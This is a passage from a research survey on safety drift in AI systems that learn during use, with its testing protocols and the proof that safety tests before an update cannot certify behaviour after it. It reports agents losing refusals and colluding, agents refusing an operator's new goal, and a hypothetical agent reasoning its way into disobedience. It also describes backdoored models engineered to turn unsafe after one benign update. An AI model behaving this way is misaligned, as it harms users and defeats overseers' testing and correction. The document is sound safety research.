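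Bosco and Srinivasan could also tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Falcon-Mamba by reading the values that control how strongly each token is written to memory. A simple classifier using these values scored 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one using only surface features such as wording scored 0.54. Harmful text can thus affect how such a model writes to its memory. But they tested prompts one at a time, so their results do not show whether a long session would weaken refusals.

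Memory layers may be safer than adapters. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied groups of weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. In both pairs of models, refusals depended mainly on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, the small networks that process each token separately, and much less on attention. Memory layers usually replace attention and leave the MLP weights unchanged, whereas the adapters in Antonelli and Feng's experiments changed both the attention and MLP weights.

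This argument has two weaknesses. First, the MLP blocks still receive the memory's output, so a changed memory could stop them from producing a refusal. Second, intact safety training does not protect a rule that appears only in the input text, such as an operator's instruction not to discuss a subject. The memory-overwriting inputs that Le Mercier and colleagues studied might make a model lose such a rule, although they measured lost information, not lost refusals.

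## Drift of behaviour in ordinary use

A model that learns from its users can change in harmful ways even if none of them sends anything harmful. Drift is a lasting change of behaviour, intended or not, that accumulates over many updates. Each update may be too small to notice.

Changes that users want also accumulate. A coding assistant that spends a month learning a team's naming rules changes as steadily as one that learns to skip the team's security checks. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs a standard from outside the model, such as a list of behaviours that must stay the same.

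A model that refuses 90% of a certain kind of request will refuse between 41 and 49 out of 50 in about 97% of tests, so a fall from 47 refusals to 42 may be random variation. Repeated tests can separate random variation from drift, because random variation doesn't persist.

Deliberate corruption can change the weights in the same way as drift, but an attacker chooses the inputs to cause that change. Screening for hostile messages gives little protection against drift, because the messages that cause drift can all be sent without hostile intent.

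### An assistant that refuses less often

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a case that is hard to classify. A coding assistant refuses a request, and the user objects that she is a security professional who needs the answer for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Many users who say this are telling the truth. If the assistant's updates reward whatever satisfies users, it learns from thousands of these exchanges that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and it refuses less often.

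This adaptation is useful for an honest researcher. But suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users who object are dishonest. If the assistant helps everyone who objects, all 1,000 may give it a good rating, because the dishonest users also got what they wanted. The ratings don't measure harm that other people suffer later. The assistant may also learn to give way whenever a user objects, even on requests unrelated to computer security.

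If the updates go to shared weights, the change also affects users who never claimed to be security professionals. The case is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how quickly a real assistant would change.

### A simple model of drift

Let x be the distance that one disposition has moved since release, and suppose that every update pushes it by d in the same direction. A restoring pull removes a fraction c of the accumulated change at each update:

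x_(t+1) = (1 - c)x_t + d

With a push of d = 0.002 per update and no pull, x reaches 2 after 1,000 updates. With a pull coefficient of c = 0.01, x settles at d/c = 0.2, where the pull removes as much as each push adds. It gets halfway there in about 69 updates.

Suppose x is the log-odds of complying with a borderline request, and the model complied with 10% of these requests at release. An increase of 2 in x raises the rate to about 45%, while an increase of 0.2 raises it to about 12%.

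Ordinary use causes large drift when many users push x the same way, as they do if nearly everyone prefers an answer to a refusal. If each push of 0.002 were instead equally likely to go either way, 1,000 of them would typically move x by only about 0.06.

An ordinary gradient step does not pull a model back towards its original behaviour, so a developer has to add something that does. Each update could include some of the original safety examples, or a penalty for moving away from the released weights. Complaints about harmful answers could also counter the drift, if the people harmed are able to complain. In a memory layer, the gate already pulls the memory towards an empty state.

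Real dispositions may not follow this equation. A penalty on distance treats harmful and harmless changes of the same size alike, so behaviour can change a lot while the weights stay close to the released version. The push can also grow as the model drifts, since a more compliant assistant may attract more borderline requests. If the push is 0.002 + kx and c is still 0.01, x settles at 0.4 when k is 0.005. When k is 0.01, the feedback cancels the pull, and when k is higher, x grows faster and faster.

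Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied conversations of eight to ten turns with all model weights fixed. At each turn they measured D, the gap between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same history. The gap fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. They fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD, which gives an equilibrium at D = -a/b. In a test with simulated customers, reminders of the original goal reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%.

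The fit is weak evidence of a restoring pull. Three of the six fitted values of b were close to -1, as they would be if D varied randomly around a fixed average, independently each turn. Another was -2.4, which implies that D would overshoot its equilibrium by more each turn. Dongre and colleagues also studied context drift, in which a model loses track of relevant information, and they distinguish this from a departure from its intended values.

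### Long conversations with fixed weights

Experiments on frozen models show how much behaviour can change without weight updates. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after an activity. In one activity, two models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas or whether to answer safety-related requests. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model changed its stated view, or chose a different action in a task where the choice implied a view.

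| Model | View after debate | Action after debate | View after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

Reading is closer to ordinary use than debate is, because nobody was trying to persuade the model. The changes after debate were probably larger than is typical, since the debates used safety questions on which models already disagreed. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its stated views, so asking a model for its opinion can miss a change in what it does.

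Agents with a clear goal can be much steadier. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund for 30 steps, with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from the simulation pressed them to reduce emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal, with only minor fluctuations. In an earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), all the agents tested drifted to some degree. Its longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

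A model can also fail by keeping its old goal when the operator changes it. In one test by Menon and colleagues, the operator changed the goal from profit to lower emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Longer contexts sometimes make models refuse more often. When *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions that contained a false assumption, Claude Haiku refused none with 2,000 tokens of context but 89.6% with 128,000. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that refusal rates in long-context agents changed unpredictably, and suggests that something other than safety training may cause some of the refusals. A rise in refusals can therefore be an unwanted change too.

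Results vary more under hostile pressure. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had first refused a dangerous request later carried it out. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Because the pressure was deliberate, these rates don't estimate drift in ordinary use.

### Feedback that rewards compliance

Experiments with agents that store notes on past tasks provide the clearest evidence that harmless experience can increase compliance with harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents collected notes from harmless tasks only, and the software added the most relevant notes to the prompt for each new task. The weights stayed fixed. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful web tasks. It includes a control in which extra instructions, instead of notes, made the prompt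 just as long.

| ASR (%) | No notes | With notes | Longer prompt, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control shows that the notes' content caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues explain that notes from successful tasks describe how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more notes raised ASR further, and runs of more than 800 steps showed no recovery.

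Some of the increase in unsafe behaviour reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness. Zhao and colleagues examined household tasks where the agent's behaviour had turned from safe to unsafe. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, they attributed 39% of these cases to notes that mainly corrected the format of its output. Before it had these notes, the agent might have attempted the harmful task and failed only because the software couldn't read its commands.

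*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent with fixed weights. After three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming problems, the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. By then, it neither refused nor produced a successful harmful result for about a quarter of the requests.

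Shao and colleagues also observed a sudden change, unlike the smooth drift in the simple model. A customer service agent remained stable for 50 rounds of simulated conversations. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its unsafe rate had risen sharply. The test had only ten questions, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain, but the refund episode recorded in the logs is a plausible cause.

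Rewards can also weaken a habit that training strengthened. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for difficult maths, then froze its weights. Using the tool carried a higher penalty than reasoning without it, and the agent kept a record of its successes on easy problems, where it didn't need the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 59% to 29% and its accuracy from 62% to 49%. The training used direct preference optimisation, which developers also use to teach refusals, but a habit of using a tool may be easier to lose than a habit of refusing.

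These studies show drift through stored text. They make the security researcher scenario plausible, but none of them updated a model's weights based on real users' satisfaction.

### Narrow training with broad effects

When updates change the ordinary weights, learning one task can affect behaviour in unrelated ones. Shao and colleagues tested this with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely gradually declined. Models trained on self-generated tasks with two other methods also became less safe, including one based on the safety-trained Llama 3.1 70B. A 7-billion-parameter computer-use agent lost its earlier caution about phishing websites.

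This is stronger evidence about weight updates than the experiments with notes, because the weights did change and the training material wasn't openly harmful. But the models trained intensively on tasks they had generated themselves, which differs from learning a little from each of many users. In Feng and colleagues' 11-message sessions, harmless training text left average refusal rates almost unchanged.

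Emergent misalignment is a more extreme form of broad generalisation. Shao and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on insecure code and found misaligned behaviour in other domains. The phenomenon is well demonstrated, but the researchers chose the insecure examples deliberately, so the study does not show whether the mixed data of ordinary use would have the same effect. A company's assistant could in principle encounter similar material if it learned from years of careless code that employees kept approving.

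Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some test questions than to others. A model's internal activations before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would become misaligned. The training also shifted activations in similar directions for training prompts and test prompts, which may explain why narrow training affects answers on other subjects. No alternative learning schedule taught the narrow task equally well while keeping the model better aligned overall.

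### Changes through reflection

An agent might also change its goals by reasoning about them. In one version of this, called value systematisation, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Suppose an assistant has learned both to follow instructions and to prevent suffering. After many conflicts between the two, it might conclude that instructions matter only when following them reduces suffering. It would then disobey instructions it previously accepted, even though no user had rewarded disobedience.

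Planning could cause an agent's behaviour to drift. An agent on a long project has to ask whether its subgoals are still worth pursuing, and the same habit could lead it to question its main goals when those goals conflict. If the agent saves its conclusions in memory or in its weights, they also affect its later sessions.

This mechanism is still hypothetical, and both of its main steps are open to question. An agent could examine its methods without questioning its goals, and good training might make its original values stable enough to survive reflection. Some reorganisation of its values would also be desirable, since people sometimes resolve contradictions in their own values by thinking about them.

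The closest evidence is about temporary changes of character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction in models' activations that corresponds to their usual assistant persona. Requests for technical explanations and clearly limited tasks kept models close to this persona, while questions about a model's own processes or experience, and messages from emotionally vulnerable users, moved them away from it. These shifts happened within conversations and with fixed weights, so they don't show that reflection reorganises goals.

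A direct test would be to train a model to pursue two goals in different settings, then put it in situations where the goals conflict. If researchers let the model save its conclusions, they could check whether it later gave up one of the goals in the original settings too.

### Spread between instances

Many copies of a model can run at once, and a change in one copy can reach the others if they share a memory or weight updates. Suppose 99 copies each add one note to a shared memory, and one more copy, whose goals lead it to try to influence the rest, adds 20. That copy is 1% of the copies but has written about 17% of the notes. Goals that lead a copy to influence its successors may therefore spread more easily than goals that don't.

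Experiments have shown that behaviour can spread between models, but have not shown this for long-term values. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the simulated fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Several models that had kept to the goal on their own, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued the drift when they received GPT-4o-mini's record. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. All the takeovers used the record of a single GPT-4o-mini run, so the rates of drift could differ with other records.

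Han and colleagues studied eight agents that could see one another's past choices. If at least four agents colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20% and the others lost nothing. One training method had reduced initial collusion from 76.8% to 57.1%, and another had reduced it to 35.7%, but collusion increased again over three rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, the agents colluded less after early failures.

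In this game, an agent can copy a profitable choice without adopting a new value. But the game does show that a group can have a threshold below which a behaviour dies out and above which it spreads. Testing one isolated copy would miss this threshold.

### Drift in a good direction

The same mechanisms could make a model safer. When Zhao and colleagues included notes about refusing harmful tasks, the attack success rate rose much less, although the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%.

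Repairs to changed weights have so far been less effective. After self-training with Absolute Zero, a short course of safety training raised one model's safe rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A developer could instead apply a little character training, which teaches the values a model should show, before each day's use. In the simple model, this training would supply the pull c. It could also correct a fault soon after users reported it, rather than in the next version of the model.

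The notes an agent saves might also reveal values that its answers don't. Suppose two agents process the same invoices equally well. One saves a note about the customer's preferred format, while the other saves a note that nobody checks invoices under £500. The second note is a reason to investigate, even though the agent has done nothing wrong yet. Some researchers suspect that choices about what to save are harder to fake than answers, but this is untested. An agent could save the second note only because past tasks rewarded speed. An agent that expects people to read its notes could also leave out anything suspicious.

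## Testing behaviour that depends on past interactions

When testers measure how often a frozen model refuses harmful requests, the result applies to every new session. If the model's weights change during use, the result applies only to the state they tested, which depends on the model's past interactions. For example, an assistant could refuse 98% of harmful requests at release and after a month of proofreading, but only 80% after a month of security work.

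Pacchiardi and colleagues write the probability of an output as p(y | z, x), where x is the input, y the output and z the system's internal state. A frozen system always starts from the same z, so testers only have to vary x. If the system learns, they also have to vary z, and the natural way to produce a realistic z is to give the system a history of interactions.

Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns, as mentioned earlier, that many current methods assume a static model. She adds that these methods are applied before release and cost too much to repeat. Her main example is the model card, in which a developer reports a model's test results at release. She also imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. Together, the companies would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and by the time a week-long test finished, the tested model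 would have updated 10,080 times. Her argument is weaker for a memory that resets after each session, because the release tests still describe the model at the start of the next one.

### Measuring a path

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system's behaviour develops over a long history. They describe behaviour by a profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse or tell the truth). They call the way this profile changes as the system learns a trajectory. Testers would map which profiles a system can reach and how often it reaches them, and forecast how the profile of a particular running copy will change.

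Testers do the mapping in a sandbox, a controlled environment that gives the system long interactions. They can write the inputs in advance, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose its next input, such as which web page to open. The sandbox periodically pauses learning, measures the profile, and then resumes learning.

Testers can then use the recordings to train a monitor. Each example contains a state, the inputs that followed and the profile that testers measured later. From enough examples, the monitor might learn that 200 messages about breaking into networks usually lower an assistant's refusal rate by five percentage points. It should also report how uncertain its forecast is. The proposal is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't show how accurate such forecasts would be.

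### One protocol, step by step

A developer could put the proposal into practice as follows:

1. Decide which users and tasks the test should represent, draw histories at random from them, and define a failure in advance. Keep hostile histories in a separate set.
2. Run each history twice from the same starting state, once with updates on and once with updates off.
3. Save a snapshot of both runs at fixed points, such as after 10, 100 and 1,000 messages.
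4. Load a fresh copy of the snapshot for each test prompt and record the answer.
5. Delete the copy, then continue the original session from the snapshot.
6. Compare the paths of individual histories as well as the averages.

The run without updates is a frozen control, which matters in ordinary use as well as under attack. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent handled 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox as the company approached collapse. Unsafe answers accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive. Without the memory-free run, a tester could have attributed all the unsafe answers to memory.

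If simulated users react to the answers, the two runs soon receive different messages. A thorough test would include both a replay of fixed messages, to isolate the effect of the updates, and reactive users, to show what happens when changed answers also change the conversation.

Suspending learning is simple for a session adapter, because the software can skip the gradient step. A memory layer has to write a prompt to its memory to process it normally, so switching off writes would change how the model handles the test. Testers should instead use a copy of the model, let it write to its memory, and delete the copy afterward. They also need a new copy for each prompt, or the thousandth prompt would go to a model that has just read 999 others.

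Deleting the copies also addresses Chan's concern that a model might learn the test if developers run it repeatedly. Developers could still adjust the update rule until the model passes, so they should keep some prompts unused until the final test.

The spacing of the snapshots also affects which changes testers can detect. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) found that networks often lost earlier skills when they started a new task and then partly recovered. Tests at the end of each task missed these temporary losses. Testing a large language model after every update would take too much computation, but testers could add snapshots just after a change of subject.

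Very different problems can produce the same average. If 1% of answers at the last snapshot are harmful, each of 300 histories may have led to a few harmful answers, or three histories may have made the model comply with everything. In the second case, the developer should find out what those three have in common. Early results can also mislead, since some agents in *BLINDSPOT* refused a request at first and later carried it out.

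### What 300 histories can show

Suppose testers draw 300 histories independently and none leads to a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 - p)^300, which is 5% when p is just under 1%. The testers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of histories. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 histories without a failure.

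This conclusion applies only to histories from the distribution the testers sampled. A sample of office work doesn't cover hospital work. It also doesn't cover attackers, who look for the worst history instead of drawing one at random. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million histories.

With five snapshots and 1,000 prompts at each, the 300 histories require 1.5 million answers. Repeating the tests on the runs without updates doubles the total to 3 million.

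Extra prompts cannot replace extra histories, because answers from the same state tend to be alike. Suppose that N answers come in groups of m, one group per history, and that r is the correlation between two answers in the same group. For estimating the average failure rate, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m - 1)r)

independent answers. One snapshot of all 300 histories gives 300,000 answers in groups of 1,000. If r is 0.1, they are worth only about 3,000 independent answers.

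Using fewer prompts per history would let testers cover more histories, but the test of each one would be weaker. If a changed state produces a harmful answer to one prompt in 500, a test with 1,000 prompts has an 86% chance of revealing it, compared with 18% for a test with 100 prompts.

Suppose that in matched runs of 300 histories, 12 fail only with updates on and three fail only with updates off. If updates made no difference, these 15 cases would split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time. The updates therefore probably caused harm, raising the failure rate by an estimated three percentage points (9 in 300).

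### Tests that follow this approach

Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closest to this protocol, although their office assistants had text memories and fixed weights. They built up each memory from harmless messages and, every 200 messages, tested 40 fixed prompts on a read-only snapshot. They counted an unsafe answer, such as telling one patient about another's treatment, only if the assistant answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from the memory.

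On simulated messages, the rate of such answers rose to 30–50% for several designs that search widely through old material. For a design that favours recent material, the rate often stayed at 10–20%. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the researchers chose prompts that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen prompts gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

Shuffling the messages left most of the increase in place, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order. This would make testing easier, because one test could cover many histories that differ only in order. This result may not hold for a gated memory layer, in which recent writes have had less time to fade than older ones.

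The researchers also built a monitor that predicts an unsafe answer from the retrieved notes before the model responds. It caught 97% of unsafe answers in a medical setting and 98% in a university setting, but the reported scores imply that about half of its warnings in the medical setting and 60% in the university setting were false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a similar monitor, trained by changing one retrieved memory at a time, that can flag which memory creates a risk. Both monitors assess only the next answer or action, a much less ambitious task than forecasting behaviour weeks ahead.

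Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps as the weights changed in the self-training experiment described earlier. They did this for only two models, too few to estimate how often such training goes wrong.

Other benchmarks measure whether experience improves a system's work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa and Ramakrishnan, 2026) compares systems with and without retained experience in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses long sequences of workplace assignments. *MedEvoEval* (2026) gave a simulated doctor the same 500 records in the same order, once without memory and three times as its memory grew. Strict accuracy rose from 9% to 34%, but the doctor had seen the records before, so the benchmark also includes 200 new cases. Safety testers could reuse these task sequences as interaction histories.

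*ATBench* (2026) tests whether monitors can find dangers in 1,000 finished transcripts. No system learns during the test, so the benchmark does not measure how learning from past interactions changes behaviour.

Few studies check whether a repair lasts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when a system resumes learning after an intervention. Because a deleted document can leave traces elsewhere in the system, testers should resume updates after a repair and repeat their measurements.

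### Simulating months of use

A test of long-term memory needs long histories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulated three months of use for ten invented people, with an average of 1,991 sessions each and about 16 turns per session, or about 31,000 turns per person. Even so, ten histories without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 26%. Three hundred such histories would take more than nine million turns.

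It is harder to make a test history realistic than to make it long. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier in March, a delivery fails in June, and the user blames the agent, which then saves a warning and changes its later advice. Testers who write each session separately can include all of these events, but the agent's choices won't have caused them. Simulated users who respond to the agent can produce chains of cause and effect, although they may react differently from real people. The agent might also recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

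Testing with real users' histories is expensive and raises privacy problems. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mental health support, used real chat logs to create simulated users, who had everyday conversations with the assistant before a crisis began. This method preserves some patterns of real use without replaying anyone's full record, but condensing the logs can lose the unusual details that cause rare failures.

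### Sensitivity to small differences

A monitor can forecast behaviour only if similar states and inputs usually lead to similar results. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may not hold for systems that learn, just as it doesn't hold for the weather.

The problem appears even with a simple rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole number from the result. If one sequence starts at 0.2000 and another at 0.2001, the gap between them doubles at each step. After 12 steps, the first number is 0.2 and the second is about 0.61. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three steps, even though the rule is known exactly.

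The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the logarithm of such a gap grows. A positive exponent means that nearby paths separate exponentially, and in this example it is about 0.69 per step. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that the exponent is never positive for the recurrent state of a Mamba layer, a result similar to the earlier one for a gated delta layer.

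A complete model also takes its own output as input, which can enlarge a difference between runs. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared runs of reasoning models that started with slightly different activations. The difference shrank while both runs chose the same tokens, but once one token differed, the runs separated quickly. Because tokens change in jumps, the researchers could not calculate a reliable overall exponent.

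In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied changes to ordinary weights. They copied a network during training, altered one copy slightly and trained both on identical data. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Pre-trained networks were far more stable, which is encouraging because a released model starts from pre-trained weights. The gaps between copies also did not grow exponentially. However, stability varied widely between tasks, and further pre-training sometimes reduced it.

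Testers could run the same experiment on a system that learns in use. They would copy a snapshot, reword one old message in one copy's history, and give both copies the same later inputs and random numbers. Two unaltered copies would show how much difference inexact arithmetic causes. If the system is chaotically sensitive, the gap between the altered and unaltered copies in refusal rate, or in another measured behaviour, would grow by a similar factor at each stage until it levelled off. A difference in wording alone would not show this sensitivity, because two runs can phrase every answer differently and still refuse the same requests.

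### Multiple attractors

An attractor is a condition that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances. Suppose an agent reads its last five notes about invoices, does what most of them describe, and saves a new note about what it did. If three notes record a check and two record a skipped check, the agent will check every invoice from then on, but if the numbers are reversed, it will never check another. A test in which all 300 histories start with mostly notes of checks would find no failures, however long it ran.

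Stored errors can reinforce themselves in a similar way. In one case from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), an agent's memory gave a user's former surname as "20" instead of "Johnson" and held several copies of that answer. Thirty sessions later, its five highest-ranked records all contained the error. The memory accepted no new entries during those sessions, so the case doesn't show whether later corrections would have helped.

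In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), copies of the same model debated 20 topics, usually for 20 turns. Each model's debates ended in a characteristic range of style and content, and repeated runs ended similarly. This is evidence that each model has a typical end state, but it doesn't show that one model has both a safe end state and a dangerous one.

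To look for several attractors, testers would start a system from many states and check whether its later behaviour falls into separate groups. They would then disturb the system, return to ordinary inputs and check whether its behaviour goes back to its original group. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses a similar method to measure how much inserted text it takes to move a model from one pattern to another while it repeatedly processes its own output. The study treats its measurements as practical signs of attractors, not mathematical proof.

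Pacchiardi and colleagues correctly argue that no finite set of tests can rule out chaos. Their claim that one diverging pair of runs can demonstrate it is too strong, because two agents with almost identical notes can also behave differently if they started on opposite sides of a boundary between attractors. Testers need to see how the gap between the runs grows to tell the two explanations apart.

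### Simpler alternatives

Testing only the released snapshot takes the least work, and every other test needs its result as a baseline. It may be enough if a memory resets often and its changes have little effect, but the developer needs to run some tests during a sequence of interactions to show this. The comparisons with frozen controls described earlier showed that updates could increase harmful compliance even when the user's messages stayed the same.

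Output filters don't require a forecast of the model's behaviour, and they can block a harmful answer whatever caused it. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend keeping them but warn that they may miss new kinds of behaviour or detect them too late. For example, a filter for dangerous instructions won't detect that an agent has stopped checking invoices.

Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that a relation between answers stays the same even if the correct answers change. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Such tests can use few enough resources to repeat often, but a car that follows the laws equally badly by day and by night would pass. Chan doubts this method would be sufficient.

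Periodic retesting is the strongest alternative because it uses real histories. If an operator tests copies of 300 randomly chosen running instances each month and none fails, the share of failing instances at that time is probably below about 1%. However, the copies contain private conversations, users may encounter a failure before testing finds it, and a model that updates every minute changes about 43,000 times between monthly tests. Sandbox tests can find some failures before release, and operators can use the monthly samples to check whether the simulated histories in those tests were realistic.

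## Why a test passed before an update does not cover the model after it

Testing long interaction histories takes a lot of work, so a developer might prefer to test the released model thoroughly with updates switched off and rely on the result later. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of such testing can guarantee how the model will behave after an update, because two models can give the same answer to every possible input and still behave very differently after the same update.

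### Two models with the same answers

The smallest example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = w2 × w1 × x. A model with weights (w1, w2) = (1, 1) and another with (10, 0.1) both return x for every x, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

Now train both on one example, in which the input is 1 and the correct answer is 2, using half the squared error. Both models return 1, so both are wrong by the same amount. The gradient for each weight depends on the size of the other weight, and a step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of each weight to the other:

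- (1, 1) becomes (1.1, 1.1), and the model returns 1.21 for an input of 1.
- (10, 0.1) becomes (10.01, 1.1), and the model returns about 11.01.

In the second model, the large w1 causes a large change in w2 and then multiplies that change by ten.

### Static and post-update alignment

Let O be a set of pairs (x, y), where y is an answer the model must never give to input x. For example, x could be a question about making a bomb and y a set of working instructions. A model f has static alignment if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O.

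Post-update alignment also involves a dataset V, on which the model takes one gradient step:

θ⁺ = θ - α ∇L(θ; V)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the training error and α for the step size. The model has post-update alignment for V if it still gives no forbidden answer after this step, whatever the step size. A step size of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so a model with post-update alignment also has static alignment.

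Bakman and colleagues prove that static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, and that no input-output test can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited questions. The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under some technical conditions, so the data in V can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers.

Safety at every step size is a very strict requirement. After one step, the model with weights (1, 1) returns (1 + α)² for an input of 1, so if 5 is a forbidden answer, even this ordinary model fails at a step size of about 1.24. The proof doesn't rely on such extreme steps, because it fixes the step size first and then constructs a model that fails at that size.

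### How the proof works

The proof replaces the last layer of a network with two linear layers, W1 and W2, and changes them to

W1' = A W1 and W2' = W2 A⁻¹

A is an invertible matrix, so A⁻¹ and A cancel and the network's answers stay the same. But the gradients change, as in the small example, where A is 10. The proof shows that some A makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer after one step on V.

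Rescaling a network with one hidden unit (an intermediate value between the two layers) cannot hide every possible answer. In the small example, a network that starts with weights of the form (c, 1/c) returns at least 1.21 after the step, so rescaling could hide an answer of 11 but not one of -5.

Two hidden units remove this limit. Suppose two models both compute x1 + x2. The first adds the hidden units x1 and x2. The second has the hidden units 10x1 - 30x2 and 10x2, and computes 0.1(10x1 - 30x2) + 0.4(10x2), which also equals x1 + x2. Both models return 2 for the input (1, 1). After both are trained for one step of size 0.1 on the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 2, the first returns 2.31 for (1, 1) and the second returns about -17.97.

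More hidden units allow more forbidden answers, because each answer is an equation that A must satisfy, and each extra unit gives more freedom to satisfy these equations. According to Bakman and colleagues, a single update with h hidden units can produce up to h - 1 chosen forbidden answers, provided the inputs are different enough from one another. A layer with 4,096 hidden units could therefore hide up to 4,095 such answers.

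The theorem applies only if the model makes at least one error on V, because otherwise the gradient is zero. Its proof uses numerical answers and a simple network that approximates the original model, so it doesn't show how to alter a particular language model.

### Language models that fail after one step

To see whether language models can have this weakness, Bakman and colleagues trained fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well as released but badly after one training step on harmless data. The data were 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers then updated the original and fragile models in the same way, with a step size of 0.0001.

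The researchers tested refusals on three sets of harmful requests not used in training. They tested honesty with trivia questions and real Google searches, on which a lying model scores poorly. The privacy test asked for facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. Training had hidden these same facts, so the test measures recovery of specific information rather than a general habit.

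The table shows the results for the fragile Llama model. Dolly is another collection of instructions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Result (%) | Before update | Alpaca, same examples | Alpaca, new examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Aegis2.0 | 92.9 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 90.9 |
| Safe answers, AdvBench | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Safe answers, HarmfulQA | 94.7 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 93.7 |
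| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 54.9 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| Correct answers, Natural Questions | 46.9 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Private facts revealed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

None of the original Llama model's scores changed by more than 1.3 percentage points after any of these updates. The fragile Mistral model failed in much the same way as the fragile Llama, and its share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 94.8% to 4.4%.

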